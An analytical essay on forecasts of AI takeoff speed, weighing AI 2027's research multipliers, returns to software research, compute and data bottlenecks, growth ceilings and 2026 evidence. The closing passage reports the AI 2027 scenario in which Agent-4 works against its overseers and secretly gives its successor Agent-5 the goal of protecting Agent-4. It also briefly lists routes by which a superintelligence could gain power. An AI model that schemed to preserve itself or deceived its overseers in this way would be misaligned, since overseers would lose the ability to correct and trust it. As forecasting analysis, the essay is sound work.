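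The same procedure gives 417 for the SAR, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reject as too high, so they rely on surveys instead. One calculation starts from a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% because research at leading companies uses more computing power, and extrapolate to 22% with a thirtieth of the computing power. (The rule they describe gives 26%, which makes little difference.) Researchers who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, so they progress 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many of them multiplies this by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. A loss of diversity roughly halves the result, to 26.

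The other calculation uses interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about almost the same situation. Their estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.5 to 20, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because the question covered all AI progress and software accounts for about half of it, then apply the same factor of 2.5, and get 24. They were surprised that the two results agreed, but both calculations take the 2.5 from their survey of eight friends, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

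The later multipliers build on the SAR's 25, so an error in that figure carries through the rest of the takeoff. The SIAR has about ten times the research taste of the best human, so its multiplier is 250. For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply that by 8, which they reduced from a naive figure of 18 because they expect diminishing returns. The poll-based estimate of the SAR's multiplier has a 90% interval of 8 to 139. The three steps take about two years in total if the multiplier is 8, and about four months if it is 139. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they had no time to model this uncertainty, so their published date ranges, though wide, leave it out.

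They also asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, three of whom gave a median of 11.5 human-only years for the step from SAR to SIAR. That is fewer than Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated, but the three expected the step to take a whole calendar year. Their figures imply an average speedup of roughly 11, compared with about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The forecasters apparently expected the work to be easier but thought AI would speed it up much less.

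### Raising the bar

The calculation also shows why a higher bar for superintelligence delays the median forecast only a little but the slow cases a lot. Suppose the bar is raised above Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of ASI by a further jump as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. Cumulative research at ASI is about 114 to 129 human-only years, depending on whether we use the worked figure or the simulated median for the last step. The extra jump multiplies this total by 2.25, adding 140 to 160 human-only years. At a multiplier of 2,000, that work takes about a month. If the multiplier rises another tenfold along the way, it takes less than two weeks.

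The extra jump takes much longer in a slow takeoff. If the gap between the median researcher and the best takes 25 years to cross instead of 5, each SAR-to-SIAR jump requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of about 12. The extra jump then takes more than 200,000 human-only years, or about a century even at a multiplier of 2,000. A stricter definition of superintelligence can therefore delay it by a month or by a century, depending on a guess about how long the gap between human researchers takes to cross.

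### Returns to research

The speed of takeoff depends largely on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as good. Doubling software quality once requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software twice as good does twice as much research each month. Each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the researchers have become twice as productive. Therefore

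length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and software improves exponentially. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. Below 1 they get longer, and the explosion fizzles out. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months and that r stays constant:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) |
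|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 3.6 years | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4 days | 10 months |
| 4 | 0.59 times as long | 20 hours | 7 months |

Raising r from 2 to 4 shortens the path by three months, whereas raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 shortens it by more than eleven years. Whether r is above 1 therefore matters far more than how far above 1 it is. The last rows follow from the mathematics but are less realistic for an actual company, because a doubling that takes 20 hours leaves no time to run an experiment of any size.

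Researchers' estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by early 2025. Their own median works out at about 4, because they think 50% more cumulative research (from 10 years to 15) would make AI about five times as productive. They report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the data and experiments that research needs. On that view, even if r starts above 1, it soon drops below it, and software efficiency improves less than tenfold before the explosion ends.

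The gap between 1.2 and 4 comes mostly from disagreement about what counts as better software. Davidson mainly measures efficiency, meaning how much less computing power the algorithms of 2025 need to match the AI of 2015. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead want to measure how much more computing power the algorithms of 2015 would need to match the AI of 2025. That number could be vastly larger, since the older algorithms may never reach that level with any amount of computing power. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who wouldn't play chess as well as the top computer programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that isn't enough.

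Their argument is reasonable, because takeoff depends on gaining new abilities as well as achieving old ones more efficiently. But they admit that progress on new abilities is harder to measure, so an estimate based on it gives a forecast only weak support. Their own multipliers also imply that r falls. From SAR to SIAR, cumulative research slightly more than doubles and the multiplier rises tenfold, so r is about 2.8. From SIAR to ASI, cumulative research almost quadruples and the multiplier rises eightfold, so r is about 1.6. Their median takeoff is fast because r stays above 1 throughout, and it doesn't require r to stay at 4.

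Some of the research on r supports an explosion, though usually a smaller one. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, based on evidence of how quickly research has improved AI algorithms. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, Davidson's 2023 model gave a 65% chance that software would accelerate by itself after full automation, with effective compute growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in the median such case. They also cite a projection from Davidson's then-unpublished work, which gave a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. Three years of progress at the present pace may not be enough to get from a human-level researcher to ASI.

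Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled this period in detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The AI Futures Project considers this the main earlier model of what happens after full automation, but objects that Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on efficiency trends to judge whether an explosion occurs. It also notes that its own newer model can include growth in a company's supply of chips.

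### Acceleration through research taste

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 replaces the human-only years with a simulation of the research process. The simulation begins with an automated coder (AC), an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This is an easier milestone than the SC, which must be 30 times as fast and as numerous as the existing staff. The AI then gets better at research taste until it reaches the SAR, after which it improves itself without human researchers.

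Taste is central because the limited supply of chips for experiments soon limits how much faster coding alone can help. Lifland told AXRP, from memory, that even unlimited coding labour speeds up research by only about 15 times in the model. But with five times better taste, the company learns five times as much from the same computing power spent on experiments.

The simplified loop has two parameters, m and β. A tenfold gain in software efficiency raises research effort by m orders of magnitude, because the better AI has better taste. Achieving that gain requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by β orders of magnitude. If m is greater than β, AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder, so the doublings speed up even without more chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β corresponds to r in the earlier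 derivation, and its threshold is also 1.

This improves on human-only years because researchers could at least look for data on the two parameters. But forecasters still have to guess how taste develops beyond the level of the best humans, and Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines.

With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Project's model gave a 26% chance that ASI arrives within a year of the AC and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. His overall estimates were 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure more than the one-year figure because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software progress, but they could lead to ASI within three years even if software progress stalls. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to move into research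 that needs fewer experiments.

These probabilities describe a slower takeoff than the 2025 forecast, which gave ASI slightly under a 50% chance of arriving within a year of the SC. Part of the difference comes from measuring from an easier milestone. Even so, in December 2025 Lifland, who had worked on both forecasts, gave a 40% chance that the whole process would take more than three years.

### Slow steps

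A common objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't do it any faster, research can go at most ten times as fast, which rules out multipliers of 250 or 2,000.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes AI would do the same research as humans, only faster. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, the law caps the speedup at a factor of two. But an AI that chose experiments three times as informative would make progress three times as fast, even if implementing them took as long as before. This is a good answer to the usual form of the objection, but it depends heavily on how far taste in choosing experiments can improve beyond the human level. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it could improve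 at least a thousandfold, based on how much human researchers differ in taste and the lack of any obvious reason why the best of them would be the limit.

A related problem remains. Training a large AI system from scratch takes months, and the median time from SIAR to ASI is only two months. Eth and Davidson conclude that there are possible ways around this bottleneck. In *AI 2027*, the company mostly continues to train its existing systems after the SC instead of starting again. This is plausible if the important discoveries can be added to an existing system. If ASI needed a fundamentally different design, the schedule would have to include at least one full training run, and two months would be too short.

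Something like Amdahl's law could also apply to the algorithms themselves. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that is good at improving only some parts of the training process. If two necessary parts each use half of the computation and AI reduces one to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling because the other part hasn't changed. They think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI should help most where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and least where checking takes a lot of resources, as in designing new architectures. Better research taste would help here only if it extended to the parts the AI struggles to improve.

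### Scarce computing power

The objection about experiments is harder to answer, because AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments on chips, and a software explosion by definition happens with few new chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only about 10% to final training runs. If thousands of automated researchers have to share those chips, most of them may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

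Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for limited computing power, which is why they estimate that researchers who are 30 times as fast make progress only 7 times as fast. If cutting computing power to a tenth always cuts the pace of research to 40% of what it was, then that pace is roughly proportional to labour^0.6 × compute^0.4. Under this rule, more labour always helps, and a thousandfold increase still makes research about 63 times as fast on the same chips.

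Economists would describe labour and computing power here as fairly good substitutes. They could instead be strong complements, like drivers and taxis, in which case extra labour soon stops helping and the multiplier levels off. The poll can't show which is right, because it asked about a tenfold cut in computing power and the difference appears at much larger ratios. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with data on how AI companies change their mix of labour and computing power as relative prices change. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, consider the findings inconclusive. A better test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but that would be expensive.

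Kokotajlo and Lifland's other replies are indirect. They point out that AI companies pay their best researchers enormous salaries, which would make little sense if only chips mattered, and that AI systems have become much better over time with the same amount of computing power. These facts show that talent and ideas are valuable while companies keep buying more chips every year, but not what would happen if talent grew a thousandfold without more chips.

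Better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues report work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 a year for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability stops rising once there is too little computing power to exploit better algorithms. Even a brilliant automated researcher's discoveries could then have no effect until someone builds more data centres. This challenges forecasts of takeoff on fixed hardware more directly than the dispute over r does, because estimates of r from past research come from years in which training runs were growing fast.

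In practice, companies won't hold their hardware fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and this economic feedback could maintain an acceleration that software alone couldn't. It works more slowly than software feedback and can also meet political resistance. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

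### Evidence from 2026

Few people now dispute that AI speeds up AI research to some degree. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. It also says that AI cannot yet design its own successor without human help, and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. Takeoff depends on whether this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if the supply of human labour and chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

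Their test multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress.

The forecast multiplies three quantities: the returns to research, the capability gained from more efficient algorithms, and the research productivity gained from more capability. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the forecast sets the returns to research at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the product exceeds 1 if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

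They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold speedup, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. The product is then about 0.56, so on these figures doubling algorithmic efficiency now raises research effort by only about half. The derivation of r assumed that it would double research effort, as it would after full automation.

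The inputs are uncertain, and the errors could push the result either way. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. With a twofold gain, the effect of each point falls from 9% to 4%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing as AI takes on more of the work. For algorithmic progress, they use a threefold gain per year but cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all parts of AI development together. If the gain is tenfold and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. The test is therefore useful for thinking about feedback, but its result for 2026 could easily be wrong.

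The measurements are also getting harder to make. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, mentioned to Lifland that METR can no longer easily run experiments on how much AI helps programmers, because few programmers are willing to work without it. Companies' own figures show a steep rise, but in code output and computing use. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Such increases don't mean that research has sped up as much, for the same reasons that an SC is estimated to speed up research by a factor of 5 and not 100.

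Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers is more relevant to the forecasts, because it concerns research taste. Models released in 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If this reflects real skill at choosing what to work on, the ability that the AI Futures Project's fast takeoffs depend on is already improving, though directing a research programme takes much more than making better individual decisions.

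METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate also fits a strengthening loop. But it can't show that the loop would sustain itself, because leading companies' staff and computing power have been growing quickly too. To separate these causes, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much companies spend on AI labour.

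Expert forecasts don't resolve the question either. In a 2025 METR study, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at prediction) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast could be consistent with the earlier ones, because AI could automate research without tripling the growth rate of effective compute if it ran into the bottlenecks described above.

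In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much faster algorithms improve when the AI working on them becomes more capable. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess this too when they chose 25, 250 and 2,000.

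## Where growth is assumed to stop

If each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before, a model can fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and r, the returns to software research, stays at 2. Each doubling then takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and all of them together take 3 ÷ (1 − 0.71) months, or a little over ten, after which the software in the model is infinitely good. Bostrom used a model of this kind in *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

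Nothing real grows toward infinity for long. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes how the physicist Heinz von Foerster found equations that matched the history of human population startlingly well and implied that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth slowed instead, and by 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The equations fitted because population really had been accelerating, but data from the period of acceleration couldn't show where it would end.

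Takeoff forecasters have the same problem. Genewein and colleagues write that in finite natural systems, frictions typically slow growth far short of infinity, which produces an S-shaped curve. For automated AI research, nobody knows where those frictions begin. A forecaster therefore has to choose a ceiling, and mostly does so by judgement. (Some models hardly need one. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. But doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations.)

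### Ten thousand or a trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, caps software efficiency by default at 10,000 times its level at the start of 2025. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the default cap in Davidson's 2023 model is a trillion, which is eight orders of magnitude higher.

A ceiling slows growth long before software reaches it. In GATE,

growth rate = growth rate without a ceiling × (orders of magnitude left ÷ orders of magnitude at the start).

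With a ceiling of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, a hundredfold improvement covers half of that range and halves the growth rate. Under the same formula with a ceiling of a trillion, that improvement reduces the growth rate by only a sixth.

Epoch calls its number highly speculative and gives three rough arguments for it:

- A theoretical result about how many parameters a network needs to fit data smoothly suggests that 40,000 would be enough for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. If better algorithms could also cut the data to 400,000 image patches, training would take about 10¹¹ operations. The system that Epoch uses for comparison took 4 × 10²¹, which leaves room for an improvement of about ten orders of magnitude.
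- A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, whereas Davidson's median estimate for training AGI is 10³⁶. That is a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.
- Algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch thinks another four are more likely than not.

The default follows the third argument, though the explanation in GATE's appendix gives it as 100,000 and the table gives it as 10,000. Epoch lets users choose any value from 50 to 10⁸, but its first two arguments both suggest a maximum above that range. The third argument is a reason to expect progress to continue for a while, not an estimate of where it stops. If progress is more likely than not to continue for four more orders of magnitude, the maximum is probably higher than that.

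The best defence of the default is that Epoch defines it as the most that "the current paradigm of deep learning" allows, which leaves open that a different kind of learning algorithm could go further. That restriction may be sensible for forecasting the economy in the next decade, but it is strange for forecasting a takeoff, in which a huge automated workforce would presumably be looking for new kinds of learning algorithms.

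Davidson's figure of a trillion has weaknesses too. Its comparison with the brain depends on a guess that AGI would take 10³⁶ operations to train. If 10³⁰ were enough, the gap would be six orders of magnitude. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, uses a different method and also gets about twelve orders of magnitude. It assumes that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations to train, five orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. It then adds four to ten more, an estimate by Davidson and Houlden, because the brain is far from the limit. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to build the brain within biological constraints. The total is nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, and more than half of the middle estimate of twelve is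 a guess about how much better than a brain a learning system could be.

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider 10,000 far too low. They doubt that AI will be anywhere near the limits when it automates research, partly because it may still learn less efficiently than people do. This seems to me a valid criticism of 10,000 as a physical limit, but it does little to support a trillion in particular.

The choice of limit could decide whether software alone gets AI to superintelligence. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, by early 2028 they will be about 27 times as efficient as in early 2025. GATE's default limit would then leave room for a further improvement of about 370-fold. At the recent tenfold annual growth in effective compute, that is about two and a half years of progress, which may well not be enough to get from a human-level researcher to ASI. Davidson's default leaves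 more than ten years of progress. However, neither model is a good guide here. The AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor Epoch claims to model well what happens after AI research is fully automated.

### The plateau in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss a ceiling on a different quantity, the AI R&D progress multiplier. They agree that it has to plateau somewhere, but in *AI 2027* it keeps rising after ASI and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. They write that they didn't put much effort into estimating the plateau because the story would go basically the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000, though their best guess is that it gets much higher.

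The multiplier of 1,000,000 is partly figurative. It compares AI with unaided humans, and at some point AI would make discoveries that humans never could, which would make the multiplier infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading 1,000,000 as a mixture of fields in which AI is 1,000 times as fast and fields in which the number is larger or infinite. That mixture can't be an ordinary average, since any average that includes infinity is infinite. It is better to read the million as meaning that AI would far surpass human science, and to leave it out of calculations.

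The figures below are a check on the claim about 1,000. They come from adding a ceiling to Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula while keeping their median inputs (19 and 95 human-only years, and multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000). Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't publish this calculation. The last column covers one further jump beyond ASI, as large as the jump from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one (SIAR).

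| Ceiling on the multiplier | SAR to ASI | One further jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.46 years | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 0.47 years | 2 months |
| 250 | 0.68 years | 7 months |
| 100 | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25 | 4.6 years | 6 years |

With a ceiling of 1,000, the multiplier stops rising two-thirds of the way through the work from SIAR to ASI. The remaining 32 human-only years of work then take about 12 days instead of 8, which delays ASI by three or four days. Kokotajlo and Lifland are therefore right that this ceiling hardly affects the date of ASI. A ceiling above 2,000 can't affect it at all, because in their forecast the multiplier doesn't exceed 2,000 until ASI has arrived. The AI Futures Project similarly says that in its newer model, the limits of intelligence slow progress somewhat but usually don't greatly affect the takeoff to ASI.

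If the ceiling is so low that research never goes faster than it does with the first SARs, the time from SAR to ASI grows from five and a half months to more than four and a half years. This case is plausible, since the FutureSearch forecasters' answers imply an even lower average speedup from SAR to SIAR. The further jump beyond ASI also takes much longer, six years instead of a month.

These calculations use medians, and a ceiling adds more time when the work is harder. At the slow end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's range, the step from SAR to SIAR needs 380 human-only years, which take about 6 years without a ceiling and 15 with a ceiling of 25. The ceiling in these calculations also limits only the speed of research, while AI keeps getting smarter. This could happen if slow experiments held up increasingly capable AI researchers. If the AI's own abilities stopped rising at the SAR level,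 ASI would never arrive, however long the research went on.

### The argument from human talent

A lot depends on whether the multiplier can get well above 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland's main evidence that it can is the variation among human researchers. In their survey, the best people at a leading AI company had about three times the research taste of the median researcher there. They think that median researcher is at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, as good as the median AI researcher worldwide, while the average person can't do AI research at all. The distribution has a long upper tail and doesn't seem to approach a maximum.

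From this they reason by analogy with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. A pile of leaves that has been on a lawn for days will probably stay for days more, and the Great Pyramid should last for millennia more. Similarly, the best possible human researcher may be about as far above today's geniuses as they are above their ordinary peers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that searching a thousand or a million Earths might turn up someone with about ten times the taste of today's best, which is roughly a SIAR. AI designers could search a much larger space than that of human minds, varying brain size, learning algorithm and architecture, so the ceiling for AI should be higher still. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the argument highly speculative and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles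 from shore.

For the human part of this argument, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that research ability follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor. If the best of a thousand researchers is 3.25 times as good as the median, the best of a million such groups would be one in a billion, but only about 3 times as good as today's best. The multiple is higher if we compare researchers worldwide. If there are 50,000 of them, which is Epoch's rough estimate, and the best is 10 to 32 times as good as the median, then the best researcher from a million Earths would be 4 to 8 times as good as today's best. Ten times is a bit optimistic on these assumptions, but it isn't absurd.

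I think the survey data are the bigger weakness. The eight respondents gave their impressions of who is best, which may reflect more than ability. Star researchers tend to get more chips, better colleagues and the most promising projects. If these advantages explain much of the gap, talent varies less than results do, and there is less headroom.

Even so, modest headroom in taste is enough for a fast takeoff, provided that the other inputs to research don't impose a lower ceiling first. A researcher with 4 times the taste of today's best would raise the SAR's multiplier from 25 to about 100, which gives ASI in 1.3 years according to the table. Ten times the taste would raise the multiplier to 250 and shorten the time to about eight months. A multiplier of a million would require 40,000 times the best human's taste if the whole increase came from taste, and nothing in the human distribution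 supports a number that large.

### Physical limits

Today's computers are far from physical limits. Forethought estimates that chips now do about 10¹³ operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹, six orders of magnitude more. The present kind of chip can achieve only about two of those six. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and a larger share, together with solar power on Earth, could increase their energy supply by another five orders of magnitude. Adding twelve for software brings the total to 23 orders of magnitude.

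Heat also limits growth, because computers turn almost all the energy they use into heat. GATE sets a ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, which assumes the most efficient chips of the present type and 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates. That is ten orders of magnitude above the 10²⁸ operations a year that Epoch assumes were available for running AI at the start of 2025.

Growth must end because energy is finite, but this tells us little about takeoff. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic debate, criticizes such objections for not quantifying how much acceleration the limits still permit. Forethought's figures suggest they permit perhaps two decades of growth at today's tenfold annual pace. But Forethought also warns that diminishing returns, regulation and other factors could slow progress long before physical limits do.

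Thorstad thinks the physical constraints are closer. He points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits are harder to keep from overheating, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect today's kind of chip to improve more slowly, but they matter less to a software explosion and don't rule out other designs.

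### Mathematical limits

Some tasks are impossible for any computer, however fast. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. AIXI, the theoretical maximum of intelligence, is also uncomputable, so no computer can run it.

Other problems are solvable but intractable, meaning the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that more computing power barely helps. If each extra element doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more elements.

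Chaotic systems, such as the weather, are similar. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, so if they double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by about 20 days.

These limits constrain people as much as superintelligence, so they don't imply a ceiling near the human level. An AI that can't solve the hardest scheduling problems exactly may still find much better approximate solutions than any person. A mathematical limit on learning itself would matter for takeoff. GATE's documentation notes that many standard algorithms are already as fast as theory allows, at least in how their running time grows with problem size. If the algorithms for training AI were equally close to optimal, software progress would soon end. Epoch's ImageNet calculation suggests that they are far from optimal, but it covers only one task and rests on a chain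 of rough assumptions.

Some supposed limits may also turn out not to exist. Much of what computer scientists believe about intractable problems rests on unproven conjectures. Genewein and colleagues include, among the AI results of 2026, candidate refutations of one such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly holds that certain logic problems always take exponentially growing time in the worst case. If a refutation survives checking, many researchers will have assumed a limit that does not exist.

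### Economic limits and Thorstad's case

The limits that could constrain growth near the human level are economic. New ideas get harder to find, and research needs data, experiments and factories. These limits are central to Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis, the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence. He disputes the assumption that growth would then keep accelerating for a long time, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

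He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. He argues that using AI to do the research doesn't solve this, because the difficulty is in the problem, not the researchers.

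This argument leaves out growth in inputs. In the semiconductor example, chips kept improving exponentially throughout those decades because companies added enough labour and capital to offset falling productivity. Thorstad replies that such increases can't continue indefinitely. In a takeoff, though, better AI would supply the extra labour, and takeoff models already account for falling productivity through r. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* makes a sharper version of the objection, that the explosion in such models depends on whether a poorly measured number is above or below 1.

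Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reserve modelling. This evidence is a serious problem for anyone who equates effective compute with intelligence. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. A takeoff forecast requires an estimate of how much a gain in computing power or software adds to research productivity, which none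 of these measures provides.

Thorstad's most useful concession is that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". The advocates he criticises imagine much larger advances, such as a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Kokotajlo and Lifland's SIAR, with about ten times the best human's taste, could fall within his concession. Their ASI is harder to fit, because the multiplier rises 80-fold, or a little over six doublings, between SAR and ASI. Thorstad's argument is strongest against the later rise to a million.

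His point about bottlenecks applies much earlier, because a single input that is hard to speed up can slow the whole process. The most likely bottleneck is the supply of chips for experiments. Epoch cites a study of 635 chip plants, which took about 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, so a one-year takeoff would end before any plant begun during it could produce chips.

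Data could be another such input. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past a shortage of high-quality data fairly smoothly by training AI on data from its own actions in simulations and in the real world. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Lifland moved his timelines somewhat later partly because it might not. Coding and mathematics provide abundant data that computers can check. In medicine or management, however, an AI may have to wait months to learn whether a decision was good, and a system far above the human level would have to wait as long as one just below it.

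## What a superintelligence is assumed to be able to do in the world

An AI that outperforms everyone at cognitive tasks still has to affect something outside its data centre before it can hurt anybody. It might persuade people to act for it, break into their computers, design a pathogen, or run factories full of robots. How well any of these would work depends partly on the AI's skill and partly on what defences everyone else has by then, such as other advisers for officials and air filters in buildings.

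### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancient ancestors but far more control over the world, thanks to accumulated knowledge and tools. A very capable AI could likewise have little power if people limited what it can access, and Narayanan and Kapoor think efforts should focus on setting those limits. People who fear superintelligence usually expect a sufficiently capable AI to acquire power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on making sure it would use that power well.

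In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows from economics to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done when a task receives more intelligence and everything else stays the same. These returns can be low because cells and machines work at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws can slow or block changes, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing faster experiments. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup.

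An AI would not need to seize power if people handed it over. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that once officials see colleagues getting far more done with AI advice, they will feel pressure to use it too, and that the AI could be making nearly all of its own company's strategic decisions within months. In *AI 2027*, the handover takes about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take much longer to change how they work, and AI's largest effects to be spread over decades.

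### The race ending of *AI 2027*

In the "race" ending, a committee of company managers and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against them. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed. Its job is to build its successor, Agent-5, and it secretly gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

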